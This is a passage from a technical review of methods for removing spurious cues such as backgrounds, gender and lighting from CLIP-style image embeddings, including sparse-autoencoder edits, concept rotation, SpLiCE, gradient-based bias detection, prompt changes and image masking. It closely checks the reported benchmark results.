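The weights affect the result only by determining which features to drop. Multiplying a direction by a positive number changes its length but not the line it lies on, so the subspace stays the same.

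The subspace also has to be small. If the chosen features spanned all 768 dimensions of the embedding, the projection would only multiply the vector by $1-\lambda$. The vector's direction would stay the same, so the predictions wouldn't change.

Projection removes more than zeroing the same features. Suppose a chosen feature has direction $(1,0)$ and activation 1, and an unchosen feature has direction $(0.6,0.8)$ and activation 2. The embedding is $1(1,0)+2(0.6,0.8)=(2.2,1.6)$. Zeroing the chosen feature leaves $(1.2,1.6)$, while projecting out its direction leaves $(0,1.6)$, because projection also removes the part of the unchosen feature that lies along the chosen direction. This helps if the unchosen feature also responds to water, but does harm if it responds to webbed feet.

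Yalavarthi and colleagues compared the two operations on CelebA, Waterbirds and FMOW with ViT-L/14 and found projection much more effective. They give the same explanation, that projection removes spurious features the selection missed, and acknowledge that it can damage nearby useful features.

The results of Bărbălau and colleagues support projection for a different reason. With the features they had chosen from labelled images, zeroing and projecting out the same directions gave similar gender mixes (0.061 and 0.067), but projection better preserved CLIP's ability to rank images by hair color. In the worst group, the area under the ROC curve for this ranking (0.5 is chance) fell from 0.755 to 0.528 after zeroing and to 0.652 after projection.

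They argue that both operations reduce accuracy so much because SAE features for gender also describe people in general. One feature can be written as $p+g$ and another as $p-g$, where $p$ stands for "person" and $g$ for the difference between men and women. Projecting out both features removes $p$ as well as $g$, and removing $p$ also removes information about hair. The difference between the two features is $2g$, so projecting out only that direction would leave $p$ intact.

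Bărbălau and colleagues therefore combined 16 features into a single direction, using a classifier trained on gender labels to set positive and negative weights. The worst-group ranking score stayed at 0.752, and the gender mix improved to 0.079, a smaller improvement than the harsher edits produced. The edit made retrieval fairer but did not make CLIP better at recognizing hair color in the worst group.

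DIAL pools the features for "male" and "female" without taking differences, so it may also remove information the two concepts share. The projection strength $\lambda$ limits this loss. On CelebA, it was 0.5 for ViT-B/32 and 0.6 for ViT-L/14.

### Which images DIAL edits

DIAL applies the projection only to images it flags as probably misclassified because of the cue. The idea comes from *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies classifiers trained on biased data.

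Their argument works with a very simple model of an image. Let the class $y$ and the background $a$ each be +1 or −1, let them match with probability $\rho$, and represent the image by the two numbers $(Ba,\,y)$, where $B$ is the strength of the background. The centroid (the average) of class $k$ is then $((2\rho-1)Bk,\,k)$. An image with a mismatched background lies closer to the other class's centroid than to its own if

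$$(2\rho-1)B^2>1$$

If 95% of the backgrounds match, $B$ only needs to be slightly above 1. Images closer to the wrong centroid are therefore the ones with misleading backgrounds. Li and colleagues find them using the true class of each training image.

DIAL has no true classes, so it uses CLIP's own prediction $\hat y_i$ for each image. It also allows the centroid to be a mixture of an average image embedding and the text embedding $t_c$ of the class:

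$$\mu_c=(1-w)\cdot\text{mean}\{e_i:\hat y_i=c\}+w\,t_c$$

An image is suspect if it lies closest to the centroid of a class other than $\hat y_i$, or if most of its nearest neighbours among the other images have a different prediction. DIAL uses 10 neighbours, or 25 on FMOW.

For CelebA and FMOW, Yalavarthi and colleagues set $w=1$, which makes the centroids the text embeddings themselves. The centroid test then flags an image only if the closest class text differs from the prediction. Zero-shot CLIP always predicts the class with the closest text, so the centroid test flags nothing on these two datasets, and every edited image was flagged by the neighbour test.

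On the other three datasets, $w=0$ and the centroids are averages of images, so the test can flag some images. But it no longer finds the ones Li and colleagues were looking for, such as a waterbird on land that CLIP confidently calls a landbird. This image would stand out if it had its true label, because it lies among landbirds. CLIP labels it a landbird like the images around it, so it passes both tests.

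The centroid test finds borderline images instead. Suppose, for simplicity, that CLIP labels an image "waterbird" when a single score is above 0, and that the average score is +1 for images labeled "waterbird" and −3 for images labeled "landbird". The midpoint between the averages is −1. An image that scores −0.5 is labeled "landbird" but is closer to the waterbird average, so DIAL flags it. A waterbird on land that scores −2 is also labeled "landbird", but DIAL doesn't flag it because it is closer to the landbird average. In this example, DIAL flags only images labeled "landbird", so editing them can only change "landbird" to "waterbird".

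### Results on the five datasets

| | Worst group, before and after | Average, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9%, 83.5% | 84.3%, 85.5% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4%, 85.2% | 81.2%, 86.9% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4%, 52.8% | 68.5%, 71.9% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9%, 68.7% | 83.7%, 82.6% |
| FMOW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1%, 19.9% | 26.0%, 26.1% |
| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2%, 68.4% | 70.2%, 70.7% |
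| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8%, 48.3% | 61.8%, 61.1% |

Worst-group accuracy rose in every row, but some gains are tiny. The COVID-19 figures are consistent with a test set of 144 images, with one more correct answer in the worst group and two fewer in the other groups.

On ISIC, the worst group gained 26.2 points while the average rose by 0.5. Either that group is a very small part of the test set, or the other groups lost almost as many correct answers as it gained. This was also the weakest edit, with $\lambda=0.2$ and features covering only 10% of the total score, so many images must have been close to the boundary between the classes.

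The gain of 36.8 points on Waterbirds with ViT-L/14 is the largest in the table. CLIP classified at least 236 more images of waterbirds on land correctly. But its total number of correct answers fell by about 65, so it got about 300 fewer right across the other three groups.

With ViT-B/32, the worst group was landbirds on water, which gained 258 correct answers while the other groups lost about 61. The improvement is smaller in percentage points, but the ratio of answers gained to answers lost is much better.

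Yalavarthi and colleagues also ran DIAL on three larger CLIP-type models. Worst-group accuracy rose in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 4.8 to 18.8 points on Waterbirds, 1.6 to 6.0 on CelebA and 0.4 to 0.7 on FMOW. In a retrieval test on FairFace, the MaxSkew of the top 1,000 images fell from 0.30 to 0.11 for gender, from 0.61 to 0.32 for ethnicity and from 1.32 to 0.95 for age.

A search without class labels sets the strength and the other parameters. For two opposing attributes such as land and water, it looks for the values that leave the edited images equally similar to both texts:

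$$\min\ \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\left|\cos(e_i^{\text{edited}},t_{\text{land}})-\cos(e_i^{\text{edited}},t_{\text{water}})\right|$$

Here $M$ is the set of flagged images, which changes from one candidate to the next because the search also tries different flagging rules. A rule can do well just by flagging images that were already neutral. The ranges of values to search differ between datasets and backbones, which leaves some decisions to the researcher.

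### Flagged images against all images

Yalavarthi and colleagues compared editing only the flagged images with editing every image. On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 69.2% with flagging and 51.6% without. In the other four comparisons, flagging helped by only 0.3 to 2.5 points.

The 69.2% is DIAL+'s result, although the comparison appears in a discussion of the method as a whole. DIAL itself scores 68.7%. The DIAL+ figure fits 1,560 correct answers out of 2,255 landbirds, and no whole number out of 642 waterbirds rounds to it. The worst group after the DIAL+ edit was therefore a group of landbirds, most likely those on water.

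Before editing, CLIP made only 506 errors across the three groups other than waterbirds on land, so its accuracy on each landbird group was at least 77.6%. Editing therefore lowered accuracy on one of the landbird groups by at least 8 points. If that group was landbirds on water, relying less on the background should have raised its accuracy.

The centroid test can shift answers towards "waterbird", which would explain the fall. The unedited ViT-L/14 is strongly biased towards "landbird" in this setup, as in the simplified example, so the test would mostly flag images near the boundary that the model classifies as "landbird". Some of these show waterbirds on land, and the edit corrects their classification. Others show landbirds, which the edit causes the model to misclassify.

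Part of the 36.8-point gain may therefore come from moving the threshold for selected images rather than from removing the background. Projecting random directions out of the same flagged images would help separate these effects.

*SEM* (Guimard, Bartsch et al., 2026) uses the same type of SAE to edit the text embeddings instead. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 39.6% to 68.4% with a higher-resolution ViT-L/14.

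### How much depends on the autoencoder

Yalavarthi and colleagues repeated four of the experiments with two other types of SAE. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Unedited | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 73.4% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| Waterbirds | 31.9% | 41.5% | 56.0% | 68.7% |
| ISIC | 42.2% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 68.4% |
| COVID-19 | 44.8% | 20.7% | 34.5% | 48.3% |

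The type of SAE hardly affects the CelebA result but changes the Waterbirds result by 27 points. On COVID-19, two of the three types, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, lower worst-group accuracy. If that group has 29 images, the unedited model gets 13 right, compared with 6 after editing with BatchTopK and 10 with JumpReLU.

These falls occurred outside the same appendix's analysis of SAE quality, which tested six configurations on only CelebA and Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy improved in all six, so the statement that it improves "across all evaluated configurations" is true of that analysis but not of the appendix as a whole.

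Yalavarthi and colleagues' claim that SAEs trained on the target datasets successfully improve worst-group accuracy is harder to defend. On FMOW, worst-group accuracy stayed at 18.16%. On Waterbirds it reached 49.3%, which is 19 points lower than with the standard SAE, though they describe it as only slightly worse.

Reconstruction quality may explain why Waterbirds is so sensitive. Three SAEs with reconstruction losses of 0.44, 0.075 and 0.019 reached worst-group accuracies of 41.5%, 49.3% and 68.5% on it, respectively, and average accuracies of 72.0%, 75.2% and 82.0%. On CelebA, the three SAEs' worst-group accuracies were within 0.3 points of one another.

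According to the main text, DIAL edits the SAE's reconstruction of an embedding, so a poor reconstruction would lower accuracy even if DIAL removed no concepts. But in the pseudocode for the parameter search, DIAL edits the original embeddings, which would avoid this loss. The code could show which version was used, but in August 2026 the official repository, *DIAL*, contained only a "Coming Soon" notice.

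The missing control is to pass the embeddings through the SAE without removing any features and measure accuracy again. Bărbălau and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting only the selected features from the original embedding.

### Concepts found by rotation

*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* includes this control, and replaces the SAE with a method that needs no gradient training. It starts from a matrix $A$ with one image embedding per row. After some rescaling, singular value decomposition finds the $k$ perpendicular directions along which the embeddings vary most:

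$$A\approx UDV^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are the directions, and each row of $UD$ records how much of each direction one image contains. These directions reproduce the embeddings well, but they often mix unrelated things. In one ImageNet example, the images that scored highest on a raw direction showed both furniture and animals.

There is some freedom to choose better ones. For any rotation $R$, the new directions $Y=VR$ and the new amounts $Z=UDR$ give exactly the same reconstruction, because $ZY^{\top}=UDRR^{\top}V^{\top}=UDV^{\top}$. The method picks the rotation that maximises

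$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\text{Var}_i\left(Z_{i\ell}^2\right)$$

This criterion, called Varimax, is higher when the amounts are either large or close to zero. For example, a 45° rotation would change an image's amounts from $(3,0)$ to $(2.12,2.12)$. The squares add up to 9 either way, but the fourth powers add up to 81 before the rotation and 40.5 after it, so $(3,0)$ scores higher. Choosing the rotation with the highest score makes each image depend mainly on a few concepts. With that rotation, one ImageNet concept consisted of butterflies feeding on flowers.

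Varimax would return some set of directions even for pure noise, so the researchers first test whether the embeddings have any preferred directions. They apply a separate random rotation to each row of $U$ and recompute the Varimax value. Repeating this many times shows which values to expect if no direction is special. They do the same with kurtosis, which is high when most amounts are near zero and a few are very large.

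For ImageNet photographs, the kurtosis and Varimax measures both lay far outside the range expected by chance. For images of random pixels, the p-values were 0.62 for kurtosis and 0.81 for Varimax, so the test correctly found no structure. The test applies to the whole collection of embeddings, so it gives no p-value for an individual concept. It also doesn't show whether CLIP relies on a concept to identify birds.

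The researchers use text descriptions to choose which concepts to remove. For Waterbirds, they write sentences that combine bird types with backgrounds, then find the ones that best match each concept. A concept counts as spurious if its best-matching sentences share a background but name different birds. For the other datasets, they compare each concept with two sets of descriptions, one about the class and one about the spurious attribute.

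Removing a concept means setting its amount to zero and rebuilding the embedding from the other concepts. The concepts are perpendicular to one another, at least in the rescaled data, so zeroing a concept there is the same as projecting out its direction at full strength. In an SAE with overlapping features, the two operations give different results.

### Results for the rotated concepts

All the experiments used ViT-B/32 and 50 concepts. On CelebA, the task was to recognise hair color, with eyeglasses as the spurious attribute instead of gender.

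| | Unedited | Rebuilt from all 50 concepts | Spurious concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.2% | 3.8% | 18.8% |

The Waterbirds result is convincing because rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything (the middle column) raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.9 points. Removing the background concepts therefore accounts for 21.7 of the 22.6 points gained. Average accuracy also rose, which it didn't when DIAL edited ViT-L/14.

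It is unclear which images the experiment used. The paper lists 4,795 Waterbirds images, the size of the training set, but the unedited model's 38.1% doesn't correspond to a whole number of images in either mismatched training group (56 and 184 images). The experiment may therefore have used different images for learning the concepts and for testing.

On CelebA, removing the eyeglasses concepts did almost nothing for the worst group. Its accuracy rose by 0.9 points, of which 0.7 came from rebuilding the embeddings. The gap between average and worst-group accuracy grew slightly, from 7.0 to 7.5 points.

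iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes and the camera's location as the spurious attribute. Accuracy tripled, but this probably doesn't mean that CLIP became better at telling animals apart. Macro recall, which averages the accuracy of all the classes with equal weight, rose only from 0.002 to 0.006. A program that gave the same answer for every photograph would score 1/182, or about 0.0055. The edited model may simply have given the names of common classes more often.

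The method may have worked much better on Waterbirds because of how it learns concepts. It uses singular value decomposition, which keeps the directions along which the embeddings vary most. Backgrounds fill much of each Waterbirds image and differ greatly between images, so they probably get separate concepts, and several of the leading concepts on that dataset did describe surroundings. Glasses change a portrait much less, so with only 50 concepts, they may share one with other facial features or not be captured by any.

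## Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

Most of the edits described so far begin with someone naming the cue. This is easy on Waterbirds, where the shortcut was built in on purpose. In a new dataset, the cue may be something nobody thought to look for, such as a device at the edge of a chest X-ray. A few methods therefore try to discover the cue from the model's features.

### Reading an embedding as a list of words

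*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpLiCE, a method that translates an image embedding into a short list of words. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of web captions, after removing near-duplicates.

Because image and text embeddings lie in separate regions of the shared space, SpLiCE first subtracts the average image embedding from the image and the average word embedding from each word, then rescales the results to length 1. Let $z$ be the resulting image vector, and let the columns of $C$ be the word vectors. SpLiCE looks for non-negative weights $w$, one per word, that solve

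$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Cw-z\rVert_2^2+2\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

As in a sparse autoencoder, the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second keeps most weights at zero. But SpLiCE needs no training because its dictionary is fixed, and every entry already has a name. Bhalla and colleagues set $\lambda$ so that each image gets 5 to 20 words.

The penalty favors one specific word over several general ones. Suppose "yellow" is $(1,0)$, "fruit" is $(0,1)$ and "lemon" is $(0.71,0.71)$. An image at $(0.71,0.71)$ can be written as 0.71 of "yellow" plus 0.71 of "fruit", with a total weight of 1.42, or as 1 of "lemon", with a total weight of 1. SpLiCE uses "lemon" because its total weight is lower, so the penalty is smaller.

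Averaging the weights over all images of a class shows which concepts tend to appear with it. In CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten strongest concepts for the class "woman". The only clothing words in the top 50 for "man" were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". Bhalla and colleagues looked through the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

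The method also exposes the Waterbirds shortcut without background labels. In the training images, "bamboo" was the strongest concept for landbirds, with an average weight of 0.0196, compared with 0.0007 for waterbirds. In the test images, where backgrounds are balanced, its weights were 0.010 for landbirds and 0.008 for waterbirds.

To remove this cue, Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear probe on Waterbirds and deleted the weights for "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Accuracy rose from 48% to 60% for waterbirds on land and fell from 98% to 97% for landbirds on land. They don't report accuracy for the two groups on water, but deleting the weights for land words should barely change it.

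SpLiCE found the candidates here, but people chose which words to delete. SpLiCE can also miss a cue, because an imaging artefact may have no common name, or another word may already cover a background. Dai and Joshi found that CLIP's text embedding for "camel" already matches deserts, so SpLiCE might account for some of the sand in a photograph with the word "camel". SpLiCE's word lists also describe what CLIP represents in a set of images, so they don't establish that a classifier relies on it.

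### Features that flip suspect predictions

DIAL+, the variant of DIAL that needs no attribute names, starts from the predictions instead. Yalavarthi and colleagues describe three steps:

1. For every image, set each active SAE feature to zero in turn and classify the image again. If the answer changes, the feature is influential for that image.
2. Flag suspect images with the same two tests that DIAL uses.
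3. Count how often each feature is influential among the suspect images, and keep the features with the highest counts.

If $I_i$ is the set of influential features for image $i$ and $M$ is the set of suspect images, the count for feature $j$ is

$$\nu_j=\sum_{i\in M}\mathbf{1}[\,j\in I_i\,]$$

DIAL+ then projects the chosen features out of the suspect embeddings, as DIAL does.

With two classes, removing a feature can change the answer only if the feature supports that answer. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the suspect images really are mistakes. The example below uses invented scores for two waterbirds on land, where a positive total means "waterbird".

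| | Beak feature | Forest feature | Everything else | Total | Removal that flips the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.01 | −0.01 | Forest |
| Barely correct | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.01 | +0.02 | Beak |

DIAL+ counts the forest feature in the first image, as intended, but it counts the beak in the second. It has no true labels to separate the two cases, and its tests can flag both.

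Even so, it often does as well as the version that knows the attributes. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| | Unedited | DIAL (attributes named) | DIAL+ (attributes not named) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 52.8% | 42.3% |
| CelebA, ViT-L/14 | 73.4% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 78.9% | 83.5% | 83.4% |
| FMOW, ViT-L/14 | 18.1% | 19.9% | 19.2% |
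| ISIC, BiomedCLIP | 42.2% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| COVID-19, BiomedCLIP | 44.8% | 48.3% | 48.3% |

DIAL+ comes within a point of DIAL, or beats it, in five of the seven rows. The clear failure is Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, where the worst group, landbirds on water, gained 20 correct answers out of 2,255. Average accuracy stayed at 68.48%, so the other groups together lost 20 correct answers.

One possible reason is that DIAL+ tests features one at a time. If ten features each encode a little of the background, removing any one of them may not change any answer, even though together they determine it. DIAL can select all ten because it compares average activations.

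Accuracy figures alone don't show which concepts the edit removed, so the success with ViT-L/14 doesn't prove that DIAL+ found the background either. Looking at the images that most activate the chosen features would check this directly.

### Following the gradient of a mistake

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (May 2026), Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues use the true class labels to find the mistakes. Their method is "label-free" only in that it needs no labels for the spurious attribute. They tested it on ordinary trained classifiers, not on CLIP.

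For each class, such as "waterbird", the procedure is as follows.

1. Collect the images that the model assigns to the class, cut them into patches, and record the activations of the last layer before the classifier.
2. Use non-negative matrix factorisation to write these activations as sums of a few concept directions, with no negative amounts. For Waterbirds, they used ten concepts per class.
3. Take the false negatives (waterbirds that the model called landbirds) and the false positives (landbirds that it called waterbirds). For each one, compute how the activations $a$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$, and take one large step in that direction:

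$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L$$

4. Check which concepts the step switches on or off.

The step changes only the activations, so the model's weights stay as they were. If $I_k(a)$ is 1 when concept $k$ is active and 0 otherwise, the bias score is

$$S_k=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|FN|}\sum_{i\in FN}\big[I_k(a_i')-I_k(a_i)\big]+\frac{1}{|FP|}\sum_{i\in FP}\big[I_k(a_i)-I_k(a_i')\big]\right)$$

where $FN$ and $FP$ are the sets of false negatives and false positives. If the step switches a concept on in 70% of the false negatives and off in 60% of the false positives, and never does the reverse, the score is 0.65. Vitry and colleagues flag every concept that scores above 0.55.

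A misclassified waterbird already has the features of a waterbird, so if the gradient adds a feature to make the model answer "waterbird", that feature is probably water. Likewise, a landbird misclassified as a waterbird has no waterbird features to remove, so whatever made the model answer "waterbird" is probably the shortcut. This reasoning is weaker when the bird is hard to see. If reeds hide a duck's bill, the gradient may add the bill, which is a legitimate feature.

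The scores worked well on Waterbirds. The concepts they flagged were consistently about backgrounds, and on average more than 80% of the pixels in the patches that activated them most were background. The flagged concepts had an average correlation of 0.39 with the true background labels, compared with 0.15 for other concepts. The gap was smaller on CelebA, where the known shortcut is gender. Flagged concepts there had an average correlation of 0.16 with gender, compared with 0.12 for other concepts.

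The method can also repair a model while it runs, by subtracting the flagged concepts from each activation vector and rescaling the result to the vector's original length. The table compares this with removing the same number of random concepts. In the biased version of Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the color matches the digit in 95% of the training images.

| Worst-group accuracy | Unedited | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
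|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (ResNet-18) | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA (ResNet-50) | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Colored MNIST, biased | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Colored MNIST, unbiased | 88.3% | 75.5% | 81.5% |

The repair clearly works on Waterbirds, where overall accuracy also rose from 82.1% to 86.4%. On CelebA, the random control varied so much between runs (±17.9 points) that it is hard to tell how much the choice of concepts mattered. On biased Colored MNIST, the edit lowered accuracy on the worst group, perhaps because color and digit shape share directions.

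The last row tests for false alarms, since that model had no color shortcut to find. At the threshold of 0.55, the method still flagged about two concepts per model, and removing them lowered worst-group accuracy by 12.8 points. Vitry and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't detect biases that don't exist, but they base this on no concept scoring above 0.7, which is higher than the threshold they use.

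Applying the method to CLIP would require a different decomposition. Non-negative factorisation needs activations that are never negative, while CLIP's embeddings contain both signs.

### When rarity counts as evidence

SpLiCE highlights concepts that appear with a class unusually often. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) propose almost the opposite rule, which treats a feature as spurious if it is strongly connected to a class but rarely active in images of that class. They apply this rule to the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLP blocks, so its weights show how features in one layer affect features in later ones.

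In a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, the rule picked out graffiti for freight cars and bird feeders for hummingbirds. Features count as "causal" if they have strong connections and often accompany the class. On Waterbirds' training images, the water background would wrongly count as causal. Chen and colleagues try to avoid this by combining images of each class from three datasets, but this doesn't help if the same pairing is common in all three.

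They also edited CLIP ViT-B/32 with a linear probe and raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%, compared with 60% for SpLiCE. Accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. However, they chose which features to edit by comparing images with land and water backgrounds, so this result does not test whether the method can find an unknown shortcut.

### Who decides that a feature is spurious

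A feature for redness in photographs of skin shows why none of these rules can determine whether a feature is a shortcut. *From What to How* describes a linear classifier that detects melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model adapted to skin lesions. One of the most influential SAE features responded to a red hue in the background. The classifier treated redness as evidence against melanoma, so making the images redder lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%.

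A feature that responds to redness is a shortcut if the redness is in the surrounding skin or the lighting, but redness in the lesion can be a real symptom, because some melanomas are pink or red instead of dark. If the feature is active in, say, 60% of harmless lesions and 20% of melanomas, those percentages don't distinguish the two cases, and neither does the effect of removing the feature on the classifier's answers. A heatmap could show where the redness is, but understanding why the location matters requires medical knowledge.

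Data from another hospital might help, since a cue that comes from one clinic's lighting should fail elsewhere. But someone still has to choose the hospitals where the classifier should work. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found the same dependence on human choices. Only 4% defined spurious correlations in terms of causes. More often, papers called a cue spurious because it fails on new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), causes harm (28%) or isn't what a person would use (18%), and some gave several of these reasons. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) likewise concludes that whether a cue is a shortcut depends on the task and its intended solution.

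Some researchers have asked people to judge which features are spurious. For *Salient ImageNet* (2021), five crowd workers looked at each feature and said whether it showed the main object, a separate object or the background. The majority judged 160 of 1,160 features spurious. For *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), human labellers identified spurious cues such as leaves for koalas and forest for mountain bikes. Both approaches work for objects and scenery, but a crowd worker may not know whether a red patch is a symptom.

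*SpurLens* (2025) asks GPT-4 to list objects that often appear with a class, then to check that each one can exist without the class, is not part of it, and does not nearly always appear with it. For redness, the difficult question is whether it is part of the melanoma, because the answer differs from one photograph to the next. A language model given only the words "redness" and "melanoma" can't determine the answer for a particular photograph.

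DIAL+ skips this decision and removes every feature its counts select. On ISIC, which also contains images of skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy but lowered average accuracy from 70.2% to 68.9%. A dermatologist could inspect the selected features before the edit and keep any that show symptoms.

*From What to How* kept the redness feature and trained a new classifier on embeddings with random changes in redness. Making the images redder then lowered accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6. The new classifier counted redness as evidence for melanoma, which the paper considers valid only if the feature responds to the lesion itself.

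## Comparison with methods that do not look inside the model, and with retraining

To find the right units to edit, someone has to label images, train a sparse autoencoder or decide which descriptions refer to the unwanted cue. Other methods try to correct the same mistakes without editing CLIP's internal features, by changing the prompts, the final embeddings or the image. Another option is to train a small classifier on CLIP's embeddings. Scores for all these methods vary so much between papers that the fairest comparisons are between methods tested by the same researchers.

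### Changing the text

Ideal Words encodes each class together with every background and averages the results. For two backgrounds, the text embedding of class $y$ becomes

$$t_y=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(t_{y,\text{water}}+t_{y,\text{land}}\right)$$

Suppose text embeddings are roughly additive, so that $t_{y,a}=t_0+u_y+v_a$, where $u_y$ is the class term and $v_a$ the background term. If each class's embeddings are averaged over the same backgrounds, the background terms cancel in the difference between the classes, leaving $u_{\text{waterbird}}-u_{\text{landbird}}$. But if the word "waterbird" itself suggests water, $u_{\text{waterbird}}$ contains some of the shortcut, and averaging won't remove it.

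Ortho-Cali also uses prompts that combine classes and backgrounds. It starts from the projection $P_0$ that removes the background directions from the text embeddings. It then looks for a similar matrix $P$ that brings together prompts with the same class and different backgrounds:

$$\min_P\ \lVert P-P_0\rVert^2+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lVert Pt_i-Pt_j\rVert^2$$

Here $S$ is the set of such pairs. The problem has an exact solution, so no gradient training is necessary.

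The prompt-selection method in *SAGE* doesn't need to know the cue. For each image, it tries many templates, such as "a photo of a {class}", and measures how far apart the class scores are under each one:

$$\sigma_j=\max_y\,\text{sim}(I,t_y^{\,j})-\min_y\,\text{sim}(I,t_y^{\,j})$$

It keeps the templates with the largest separation and averages their class scores.

CLIP can be confident and wrong, so a large separation doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Suppose a waterbird on land scores 0.27 for "waterbird" and 0.26 for "landbird" under one template, and 0.22 and 0.26 under another. SAGE would choose the second template because its scores are further apart, but that template gives the wrong answer. The paper argues that biased prompts bring the class probabilities close together, but its proof assumes that a biased prompt gives the true class a probability near zero, which would make the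 separation large. In the paper's experiments, SAGE raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 27.6% to 47.8% with ViT-L/14, but lowered it from 50.0% to 47.0% with ALIGN, another image-text model.

### Shifting the image embedding

RoboShot queries a language model for harmful and helpful differences between the classes, then removes the harmful directions from the image embedding and amplifies the helpful ones. Adila and colleagues give an example in which the harmful direction is only approximately right. The embedding of an image of a landbird on water has 0.7 units of "water" and 0.3 of "landbird". Each class embedding has 0.4 units of the matching background and 0.6 of the bird. If land is the negative of water, and waterbird the negative of landbird, the image scores +0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird".

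Suppose the language model's phrases give a direction with 0.9 units of "water" and 0.1 of "landbird". Projecting out that direction leaves −0.02 units of "water" and 0.22 of "landbird". The scores become −0.14 and +0.14, so the prediction is now correct, even though the edit also removed some evidence about the bird.

In the experiments of Yeo and colleagues, this removal step accounted for all of RoboShot's gain on Waterbirds, since amplification alone brought no real improvement. Removal depends on the language model naming the cue, which did not work for gender. On GenderBias-VL, RoboShot increased the average accuracy gap between men and women on all three backbones, for example from 16.3 to 18.3 points on ViT-B/16. Yeo and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's safeguards stopped it from identifying gender as a source of bias.

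TIE shifts each image embedding $e$ along a text direction $v_a$ for the image's background $a$:

$$e\leftarrow e+\lambda_a v_a$$

TIE shifts the embeddings of all images with the same background by the same amount, which preserves the differences between them. Projection would erase all their differences along $v_a$, including any that help to identify the bird. But TIE requires the background label of each image, for which a version called TIE* substitutes CLIP's prediction.

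### Changing the picture

*SegDebias* (Wu and Cai, 2025) changes the image before CLIP classifies it. The user names the part that matters, such as a bird. An object detector finds it, and a segmentation model traces its outline. The method then adjusts the rest of the image until it is equally similar to every class prompt, puts the named part back and classifies the result.

On ViT-L/14, editing CLIP's internal features raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 45.3% to 71.6%, compared with 68.8% for Ortho-Cali. Keeping only the bird in each image gave 56.5%, and filling the background with noise gave 33.9%. Apparently, neither a blank background nor a noisy one is neutral for CLIP. The method worked less well on smaller backbones. On ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.5% to 50.2%, while average accuracy fell from 69.1% to 61.1%.

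Erasing the background can also do serious harm. In *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, Zawish and Davy (September 2026) tested a masking method on a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B. The method groups image patches automatically, blacks out everything outside the supposed object and keeps half of the patches to save computation.

| Worst-group accuracy | Unedited | Background masked |
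|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50.8% | 67.3% |
| UrbanCars | 22.8% | 40.3% |
| CelebA | 79.6% | 64.7% |
| MetaShifts | 86.7% | 52.2% |
| ImageNet-9 | 87.5% | 26.3% |

Accuracy in the worst class also fell to zero on two ordinary object datasets. The introduction gives relative gains of 82.5% on UrbanCars and 25.6% on Waterbirds, but the results in the table work out to 77% and 32%. Part of the Waterbirds gain may not come from finding the bird, since FastV reached 59.3% by dropping half of the patches according to attention, without masking anything.

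Zawish and Davy propose a test to predict whether masking will help. It compares how well the background patches and the object patches match a general prompt such as "a photo of a bird":

$$\text{SIM}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left(\bar{s}_{\text{background}}(g)-\bar{s}_{\text{object}}(g)\right)$$

Here $G$ is the number of groups, and $\bar{s}$ is an average similarity. A positive value means that masking should help. The sign was correct on seven of eight datasets, if we count one where accuracy was zero both before and after masking.

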